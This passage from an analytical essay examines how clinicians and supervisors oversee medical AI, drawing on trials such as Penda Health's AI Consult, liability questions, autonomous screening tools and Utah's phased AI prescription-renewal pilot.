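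The hospital can estimate *c* by planting errors, and *f* by asking a second clinician to check a sample of the reviewer's changes against the record. It can estimate *e* by running the AI silently for a period while experts check a sample of its outputs. It can then calculate whether its reviewers are removing more errors than they add, and will need to do so again whenever the model changes.

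## The clinician as final decider, and who answers for the decision

A clinician who reviews an output judges whether it is correct, while the final decider chooses what to do for the patient. The decider weighs the output along with the examination, the patient's history, the treatments the hospital can offer and what the patient wants. She may therefore have good reason to act against a correct output.

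### Acting against a correct output

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. She judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag and the tool is wrong, the patient has an unnecessary needle biopsy. If she overrides the flag and the tool is right, cancer treatment starts late.

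In a hypothetical example, a clinician judges 1,000 nodules to be cysts, but 10 are cancers. The tool flags 8 of the 10 cancers and 99 of the 990 cysts, so 7.5% of the 107 flagged nodules are cancers. If she orders a biopsy for all 107 patients, 99 of them have an unnecessary one. If she overrides every flag, the 8 patients whose cancers were flagged are diagnosed late.

The better choice depends on how bad each mistake is for the patient. If a late diagnosis would be *r* times as bad for her as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is the better choice when the chance of cancer is greater than 1/(1 + *r*). For a patient who considers a late diagnosis 20 times as bad, the threshold is 4.8%, so she should have the biopsy. For a patient who considers it 10 times as bad, perhaps because she is frail and dreads the procedure, the threshold is 9.1%, so she should not. The tool's output and the endocrinologist's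 reading of the scan are the same for both patients. A researcher who scored the decisions only by whether the nodule turned out to be cancer would miss why they differed.

The tool might be right far more often about nodules in general than about those the endocrinologist has already judged harmless, so a manufacturer's overall accuracy figure doesn't give her the 7.5% she needs. She also has options that a simple flag leaves out, such as repeating the scan in a few months.

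### Authority, freedom and grounds

A hospital policy that lets the clinician make the final decision gives her formal authority. She has practical freedom to override the AI if doing so doesn't take too much time or paperwork, or damage her reputation too much. She has independent grounds for her decision if she knows things about the patient that did not come from the AI.

A clinician can have the authority and the grounds to overrule an AI tool but limited freedom to do so. When a tool flags a nodule for biopsy, the endocrinologist has the authority to decide, and she has grounds because she can see the nodule for herself. But Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that to override the tool she must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. Accepting the flag spares her that work. On a full clinic day, she may order biopsies that she considers unnecessary,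 and the records will show that she agreed with the AI.

A doctor who approves prescriptions using an AI's summary of an online questionnaire may be free to reject any of them, but she has little basis for doing so if she has never spoken to the patients. Phoning them might give her that basis, which more authority would not.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who set four conditions for effective human judgement. Clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. The list covers authority and freedom well, but a final decider also needs knowledge of the patient. If the endocrinologist knew the tool's error rates but hadn't looked at the scan, she would have no way to judge this nodule.

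In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that such conditions are often missing. They say time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints frequently reduce human oversight to a cursory approval. This claim is an argument rather than a measurement, but reviewers' error rates in experiments make it plausible.

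### The patient as a decider

Calling the clinician the final decider leaves out the patient, who decides whether to accept the treatment the clinician offers. Outside emergencies, a competent adult can normally decline any treatment, but she usually can't make a doctor provide one that the doctor considers wrong. For young children, parents or guardians normally give consent.

The patient also needs information to use her authority. If the endocrinologist overrides the flag and says only that the nodule is a cyst, she in effect makes the patient's choice too, because the patient can't weigh a 7.5% chance of cancer against a biopsy without knowing that anything suggested cancer. But if she mentions the flag, she has to explain why she disagrees with it, which takes time and may frighten the patient.

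Patients increasingly bring AI advice of their own. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, physician Rajiva Gupta describes a doctor who asks an AI about drug interactions while the patient, at home, asks an AI whether the diagnosis is right and the drugs are necessary. Neither may know that the other has consulted an AI. If both use the same model, its agreement with the doctor may reassure the patient more than it should, since it could be repeating the same mistake to both.

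Patients and hospitals may also want different things from the clinician, as Nicholson Price, a lawyer who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, discusses in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (Price 2024). System designers usually want the physician to make the results more accurate overall. A patient would probably prefer a physician who puts that patient's own outcome first, even if that makes the system less efficient. The physician may also be expected to protect dignity and physicians' jobs, two of the purposes listed in *Humans in the Loop*. Price warns that these expectations can conflict without anyone noticing unless someone designs the physician's role carefully.

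### How well clinicians decide with AI

The easier way to judge a clinician who uses AI is by whether she does better with it than without it. A harder test is complementarity, which Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, define by whether the team outperforms humans alone or AI alone. A clinician can easily do better with AI without the team passing this harder test. (Baum and Laux use "complementary" to mean that the human's judgement is independent.)

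Suppose a clinician and an AI each diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 70 of them, only the AI is right about 20, only the clinician is right about 5, and both are wrong about the other 5. The clinician alone scores 75 and the AI alone scores 90. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 95. When the clinician sees the AI's answers, she keeps the 70 correct answers they share, switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where only it is right, and keeps her own in 4 of the 5 cases where only she is right. She now scores 86, which is 11 more than she scored alone but 4 fewer than if she had always accepted the AI's answer.

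In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, the language model GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning on real patient cases, compared with 76% for physicians who used it, according to the medical reference service epocrates. A meta-analysis that Vaccaro and colleagues published the same year statistically combined the results of 106 experiments on humans working with AI. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics. Humans and AI together did better than humans alone when the humans were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

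Medical Economics reports an argument, based on these findings, that a physician in the loop tends to worsen outcomes once an AI is reliably better than physicians at a task. The arithmetic above shows how this could happen, but Goh and colleagues scored reasoning on cases where no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so their study did not measure patient outcomes. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) adds that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced generative AI system. It accepts that the results contradict what it calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, which holds that a human with a computer will do better than either alone.

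The pattern extends beyond language models. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* describes an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which AI improved clinicians' performance, though clinician-AI teams rarely achieved full complementarity. Gupta, apparently describing the same analysis, reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

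Junior clinicians gained more from the AI than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made a first judgement before seeing the output. The studies differed in many other ways, so the order may not be the cause. If it is, hospitals that ask clinicians to judge first give up some of the AI's benefit to keep a record of their clinicians' independent judgement.

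Clinicians can also perform worse than the AI because they trust it too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI did better than 78% of the radiologists on a common measure of how well a reader separates sick from healthy patients, and better than 90% on a measure of the size of errors in probability estimates. Yet AI assistance did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. His team attributed this to "automation neglect", giving the AI's output less weight than it deserves. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain.

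Automation bias and automation neglect need opposite remedies. Warning all of a hospital's radiologists to be more sceptical of the AI may improve the performance of those who follow it too readily but harm the performance of those who already ignore it. Rajpurkar proposed showing clinicians the AI's answer only when they are unsure, and leaving the AI to handle the cases where it is confident. The clinician would no longer be the decider in those cases.

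What clinicians know about a model also changes how they use it. Price describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Farronato in which physicians received explanations of a model's recommendations. Physicians did better than the model alone when they received a lot of accurate information. They did worse than it when they received only a little accurate information, or a lot of information that was partly inaccurate.

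According to Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the most reliable diagnoses came from combining the answers of several humans and several AIs. Humans and AI systems made different kinds of mistakes, so one could often make up for the other. In the example of 100 patients, the clinician could make up for the AI's mistakes in the 5 cases that only the clinician diagnosed correctly. A formula that combines everyone's answers can use the clinician's answers in those cases without asking the clinician to decide whether to believe the AI. The study used only written case descriptions, so nobody knows yet whether the advantage would hold with real patients.

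The evidence above is mainly about finding the right diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, including 140 of 17,463 records. Most of the evidence concerned diagnostic interpretation, fewer studies examined treatment decisions, and researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently. A final decider mostly chooses treatments, so most of this evidence is about a related task rather than the decider's main one.

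### When the AI checks the clinician

Clinicians usually check the AI's work, but at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, an AI reads what clinical officers type and looks for mistakes. The officers, who see the patients, have three years of training and a supervised internship. They treat everything from coughs to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult. When an officer finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the drugs, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the language model GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must read and acknowledge before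 she can continue, but she does not have to follow the advice. The AI therefore acts as an output reviewer of the officer's work, and she remains the final decider.

The design affected whether officers could use the advice. In an earlier version, they had to click a button to ask for it, and used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when a patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back, even though she had full authority to do so, so Penda moved the check earlier. It also made the red alerts less sensitive to gaps in the patient's history, because early versions interrupted officers too often.

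Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics to 106 clinicians, about half of whom had AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the written records for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. These figures imply that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half.

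The officers also seemed to learn from the alerts. During the study, the share of visits in the AI group that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several members of the research team worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model. The raters saw only the records, so they could have mistaken better notes for better care.

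In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. A panel of family physicians judged these events without knowing which group each patient was in.

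Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher).

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 analysed patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the difference between the raw totals partly reflects differences between the clinics. Either way, the trial did not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, and they estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more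 per 1,000 patients.

In 2,000 visits that the panel reviewed, officers with the AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. Better decisions on paper may not have led to better health within two weeks because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, and others can't afford or don't take what they are prescribed. Two weeks is also a short follow-up. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the defect on any other day. The child may need an operation, and a 14-day follow-up would probably miss most of the benefit of the referral, though one case can't establish how often this happens.

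The trial also shows how clinicians used their authority to disagree with the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel then judged whether each officer's response was justified.

| Officer's response to the red alert | Cases | Panel considered the response justified |
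|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 (8%) |

These officers were free to override the advice, since nobody rewarded them for following it or forced them to. By the panel's standards, they mostly used that freedom badly. But officers may not record some good reasons for ignoring an alert. A mother might say that she can't pay for a blood test, or a patient might refuse an injection, and an officer with a full waiting room might not write it down. If Penda asked for a one-line reason whenever an officer rejected a red alert, it could tell a considered rejection from a missed warning. A longer form would have the same problem as the paperwork in the thyroid case, since officers might agree with the AI to avoid filling it in.

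Patients learned during consent that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but they never saw its screen and did not know which group they were in. They therefore could not have known when an officer dismissed a red alert. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected a dismissed alert either.

### Who takes the blame

The Kenyan officers kept full responsibility for their patients' care, with or without the AI. This is the usual position, and it seems fair when the clinician really controls the decision. M. C. Elish, one of the two researchers behind the term "liability sponge", uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having little control over it. This protects the system and the people who built it, much as the front of a car is designed to crumple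 in a crash and protect the people inside.

The thyroid case fits the description only in part. The endocrinologist can see the nodule and has control over what happens to this patient, but not over the images the developers used to train the tool, the threshold at which it raises a flag, or the hospital's decision to buy it. If the tool flags too many cysts, she has to deal with each false alarm separately, and with the consequences when she dismisses a correct flag.

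To win a malpractice claim, a patient generally has to show that the clinician gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and that this caused harm. If the endocrinologist overrides the flag and the nodule turns out to be cancer, her reading of the scan may still have been reasonable, but the patient's lawyer can point to a recorded warning that she chose not to follow. If she accepts the flag and the biopsy finds a harmless cyst, the biopsy turned out to be unnecessary, but few patients would sue over it, so most of the legal risk comes from overriding the flag.

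That risk can change her decisions. The earlier calculation favored leaving the nodule alone for the patient who considers a late diagnosis only 10 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. An endocrinologist who also weighs the danger of a lawsuit will recommend the biopsy anyway. She is still formally free to decide, but her decision now protects her and leaves the patient worse off. Clinicians ordered tests defensively long before AI, but a tool that records a warning for every suspicious nodule gives them many more occasions to do so.

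What counts as reasonable care may also change as more clinicians adopt a tool. When few endocrinologists use such a tool, one who overrides it in favour of usual practice can say that her colleagues would have done the same. That defence becomes weaker once most of them use the tool and follow it, even if its accuracy has not improved.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They argue that it relies on the fragile assumption that clinicians who are already short of time can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems. They are also concerned about tools that no regulator has examined, such as general-purpose chatbots in primary care and risk scores that hospitals develop for their own emergency departments. The clinician may be the only person outside the development team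 who checks such a tool.

Doctors have always relied on equipment they can't inspect, but they don't normally answer for its faults, so the comparison does little to defend the present arrangement. If a doctor acts reasonably on a potassium result from a faulty analyser, the hospital laboratory answers for the result and she answers for what she does with it. A similar division for AI would make the developer answerable for whether the tool performs as described, the hospital for whether it suits local patients, and the clinician for how she applies it to the patient. The objection from Toro-Tobon and colleagues applies most strongly when the clinician has to carry the first two duties as well as her own.

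In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) observes that regulators and hospitals can do some of the work of making sure an AI is safe, but leave much of it to the individual provider. He argues that research shows providers are poorly prepared for this burden, and that giving the physician final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice".

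In an interview with Michigan Law, he explains that clinicians are often ineffective in the role, unavailable for it, or both. They are ineffective partly because of time pressure and automation bias, and many trained before anyone taught doctors how AI fails. Unavailability is harder to fix with training. If a tool can do work that used to need an ophthalmologist, but a hospital may use it only when an ophthalmologist checks its answers, patients in places without an ophthalmologist gain nothing from it.

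Price wants hospitals to say what they expect of the human, monitor how the human and the AI perform together, and accept that some settings will have no human in the loop. His argument is stronger when the clinician's role is to check the model than when it is to make the decision, because a clinician who is bad at spotting a model's errors may still be good at finding out that a patient would rather not have an operation.

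### How the public assigns blame

In the first of two experiments in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 299 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, considered an adverse event that involved an AI alone, a physician alone, or both. They rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action. They held the hospital most responsible when the AI had acted alone (an average rating of 5.80), less when a physician and an AI had worked together (5.10), and least when a physician had acted alone (4.67).

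The second experiment, with 602 people, distinguished three kinds of collaboration between the physician and the AI: autonomous, sequential and interactive.

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
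| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

A physician's involvement did little to protect the hospital from blame unless the collaboration was interactive. In the autonomous and sequential versions, people did not react reliably differently than they did to an AI acting alone. In the interactive version, they held the hospital about as responsible as if the physician had acted alone. The average score for legal action in that version was about half a point lower than for the AI alone, but a difference of that size could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.068).

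Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the researchers work, interprets the results as support for visible and meaningful physician oversight. The results also show why a hospital might make oversight visible without making it meaningful. All the participants considered a case in which a patient was harmed, and they blamed the hospital less in the interactive version, even though the physician's involvement had not prevented the harm. Because all three measures concern the hospital, the experiments can't show whether the blame shifted to the physician, which would make this a moral crumple zone, or whether people found the harm more excusable when a doctor had taken an active part. Participants' statements that they would sue are also weak evidence of whether they would actually do so, and weaker evidence of how a court would rule.

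### The case for a clinician who decides

One argument for having clinicians make the final decision is that they know things the AI doesn't. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* contrasts the AI's ability to recognise patterns at scale with the clinician's "contextual, holistic judgment". An AI that reads only the record can't smell alcohol on a patient's breath or notice that his wife answers every question for him. But this advantage depends on what the clinician finds out. A doctor who spends the visit looking at the same record as the AI has little context to add. Developers can also give an AI more context, as Penda did by including local guidelines in its AI's instructions.

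A firmer reason is that treatment decisions depend on values. Gupta points out that automating a diagnosis can't settle whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or wanted. The calculation for the thyroid nodule needed a value for *r*, which more accurate software could not have supplied. That value has to come from the patient, usually through a conversation in which she works out what she is afraid of. An AI might one day be good at such conversations too, which would weaken the case for the clinician as final decider but not the case for the patient's own authority.

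This also limits what we can conclude from studies in which the AI beats the physician. Gupta cites a test of an autonomous system called MIRA on 311 cases with simulated health records, in which MIRA's diagnoses were correct 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for physicians. Results like this are a reason to give the AI's diagnosis more weight, but they don't establish whether a frail man of 85 should have the operation that the diagnosis would normally lead to. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decisions, as Medical Economics reports. A hospital could follow that position when choosing treatment and still decide that physicians should not routinely change the AI's reading of a particular kind of scan.

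Accountability requires someone who can explain the decision to the patient, correct it if possible and answer for it if not. A clinician can do this, and a patient who has been harmed may want to hear it from a person. But Crootof and colleagues argued that giving a clinician this role is legitimate only if she really has the means to decide. Otherwise, someone who could not have acted differently apologizes to the patient, and the people who could have prevented the harm never hear about it.

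In a 2023 survey of about 2,000 Americans (Scimex, *Most patients don't trust that AI will be used safely*), 65.8% had low trust that their health system would use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool didn't harm them (Malcom, *Adults don’t trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm*). People who trusted their health system more in general were also more inclined to trust it with AI. A hospital might hope that a familiar doctor would also make patients more inclined to trust its use of AI.

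A doctor who discloses using AI may lose some trust. In January 2025, researchers showed 1,276 American adults fictional online advertisements for physicians. According to Open Minds' *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings*, people rated the physicians as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic if the advertisement mentioned that they used AI, even for administrative work. The physicians in the advertisements were strangers, though, and a patient who has known her doctor for ten years may react differently.

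## People who supervise an AI that acts first

Some clinical AI systems issue a result or take a step on their own. The supervisors responsible for them can turn the system off, but they do not approve each result or step in advance. By contrast, a clinician who reviews a draft or chooses a treatment acts before anything happens to the patient.

Supervisors can set limits beforehand, audit a sample of cases afterwards, and take over cases that the AI passes to them (escalation). Poursoltan and colleagues would judge such an arrangement by whether the AI escalates the right cases and whether people find its errors while they can still correct them. The table applies the second test to five systems.

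| System | What the AI does alone | Who can step in, and when | Can this still help the same patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore, an eye test for people with diabetes | Settles whether the patient needs an eye specialist | The specialist, after a positive result; the patient's own doctor, at any time | Yes after a false alarm; after a missed case, often only at the next yearly test |
| ChestLink, for chest X-rays | Reports some X-rays as normal | The doctor who ordered the X-ray; later, an auditor | Only if the doctor doubts the report or the auditor happens to pick it in time |
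| UpDoc, for insulin | Changes the dose within preset limits | The clinician who set the limits; the patient, before injecting | Yes for the next dose, but not for one already injected |
| Doctronic in its later phases, for repeat prescriptions | Sends the renewal to a pharmacy | The pharmacist, before dispensing; a physician, afterwards | Yes before dispensing; afterwards, only while the patient still takes the drug |
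| Transpara in the MASAI trial, for mammograms | Sets whether one or two radiologists read the images | The radiologist who reads them | Yes if she sees the cancer; if she is the only reader and misses it, nobody reads the images again |

### Results that no specialist reads

LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff in a primary care office take two photographs of each eye, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

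The FDA limited the test to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excluded pregnant patients and those with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. The office staff have to apply these limits because the software receives only photographs, with no record of symptoms such as a week of seeing dark spots.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) compared the software's results with expert readings of more detailed images for 819 patients. The software detected 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. It cleared 581 patients in total, and 25 of them, about 1 in 23, needed a specialist.

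In ordinary use, an eye specialist would examine the 65 patients with false alarms and correct the mistake at the first visit. No one would examine the 25 patients whose retinopathy the test missed. The disease usually progresses slowly at this stage, so many of them would lose little by waiting a year if they came back for the next test.

This has to be weighed against what happens without the AI, when many patients get no eye examination at all. A specialist might miss fewer cases if she examined everyone, but she can't find disease in patients who don't come. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes. All of those offered the autonomous test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those told to see an eye specialist.

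ChestLink, an AI tool from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It reports a chest X-ray by itself only if it finds nothing abnormal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. According to Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*, the tool removes normal X-rays from the radiologists' list, and a human regularly audits a sample of its outputs. Hardian, a consultancy that has Oxipit as a client, presents the tool as a model for others.

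In an independent test, reported in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Expert readers considered 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal. ChestLink marked 1,090 of these as abnormal, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. By comparison, the hospitals' own radiology reports had missed 39 of 597 critical X-rays.

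It achieved this with a very cautious threshold. ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, less than 8% of all the X-rays in the study. It also cleared 10 abnormal ones, so 1 in 13 of its "normal" reports was wrong, although only one of those errors was critical. Radiologists would have had to read everything else. A hospital with healthier patients would save more work, and it could save still more by adjusting the threshold to clear more X-rays, but it would have to expect more misses.

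With both systems, a specialist sees the patients the AI flags and so corrects its false alarms as part of routine work. A missed case is discovered only if the patient gets worse, someone repeats the test or an auditor selects the case for review. A hospital that counts its specialists' corrections will therefore learn much more about false alarms than about missed cases.

### Limits set in advance

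UpDoc tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The FDA cleared it in 2025. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians set its targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help.

For example, a doctor might set such limits for a patient starting on 20 units of insulin a day, with a target of 90 to 130 milligrams of sugar per decilitre of blood before breakfast. She allows the software to add 2 units every three days while the readings stay above the target, up to a maximum of 40 units a day. If any reading falls below 70, the software must stop and refer the patient to her. If the readings stay near 180, the software raises the dose to 22 units and then 24, and the doctor need not know about either increase.

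A limit of this kind applies to every dose, unlike an audit, and takes effect before the patient injects. But it protects him only against dangers the doctor foresaw. If jam on his finger made his blood sugar reading too high, or if he is vomiting and can't eat, 30 units may be too much even though the limit is 40. The software can take the vomiting into account only if it asks about it or he mentions it.

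In a Stanford trial published in 2023, Nayak and colleagues randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to eight weeks with either a voice assistant that adjusted insulin in a similar way or ordinary care. Patients with the assistant reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while more than half of the others had not reached theirs after 56 days. Blood sugar came under control in 13 of 16 patients with the assistant and 4 of 16 without it. The trial was very small, and the advantage may have come just from adjusting the dose more often than a busy clinic does, though that would still be a good reason to let software make the small adjustments. Sixteen patients are also far too few to show how often a rare, dangerous dose would go uncaught.

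### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI that renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose, then asks about the drug's effects,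 side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It escalates the case to a physician if the database shows a different dose, if the answers conflict or if the case is too complex. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

Under the agreement, human review becomes lighter in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The AI acts first only from the second phase, when it sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients directly to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

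Throughout, pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician before handing over the drug. *Keeping an Eye on AI* points out that an overseer needs the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to act on it. The pharmacist has the control, and she may notice a clash with another drug she has dispensed. But she did not hear the patient's interview with the AI, so she may have no reason to suspect that the AI never asked about his fainting spells.

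A physician who reviews the renewal afterwards may still be able to help, depending on the delay. If she finds the error within a few days, she can phone the patient. If she reviews renewals only once a month, a patient on a 30-day renewal may already have taken every tablet.

### What the early results can show

The pilot went live in January 2026. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and it asked the state to suspend the program. The state replied a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It kept the pilot going and stressed that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

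The state then published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that is about 655 renewals the first physician accepted, 65 renewals the physician questioned, 193 appropriate escalations and 87 overly cautious ones.

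A second physician reviewed only the renewals on which the first had disagreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This is weaker support for the AI than it seems, because the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician might have objected to some of the renewals that the first accepted.

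State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, describes the same result as reviewers agreeing with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This offers little reassurance because the reviewers judged the renewals only on what the AI had gathered, and someone who reads only the AI's interview can easily miss a question it should have asked. The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

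About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A physician had to authorise every renewal during those months, so the absence of serious incidents is better evidence of how safely the AI and the physicians work together than of how safely the AI would work alone.

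Seven months into the program, Doctronic was still in the first phase. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors remained in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work". The state has made it harder to leave that phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that 250 filled prescriptions in total used to be enough, but each group of drugs now needs its own 250 and the office's approval. This change is sensible because Doctronic's original list of about 190 drugs included both allergy tablets and blood thinners. Under the old rule, the AI could have qualified to renew blood thinners on its own after mostly harmless prescriptions.

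The state also removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. The pilot's first term was due to end in October 2026, and the office would decide whether to continue it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the program.

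Utah has given similar phased terms to other companies. Nolla Health's AI, which began seeing patients in October 2026, goes further than Doctronic's because it chooses a new treatment. It may prescribe eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a physician checks prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients, prescriptions for the next 400 are reviewed weekly, and at least 10% are checked monthly after that. According to the state's FAQ, a severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back full human review. Another company, August AI, will renew prescriptions for stable adults, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that its software also screens patients for suicidal thoughts.

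### The cases that nobody escalates

Escalation depends on the AI detecting cases it may get wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues describe some predictive models that can return "I don't know" when a patient is too unlike those in their training data, but a model that is wrong with high confidence won't flag the case for help.

Suppose 1,000 patients ask for renewals, and 10 of the renewals would be unsafe. The AI escalates 280 requests, the same share as in Utah, and these include 9 of the unsafe ones. A physician can stop those 9. The tenth goes to the pharmacy with 719 safe renewals. An audit of 10% of these 720 renewals has a one-in-ten chance of including the unsafe one.

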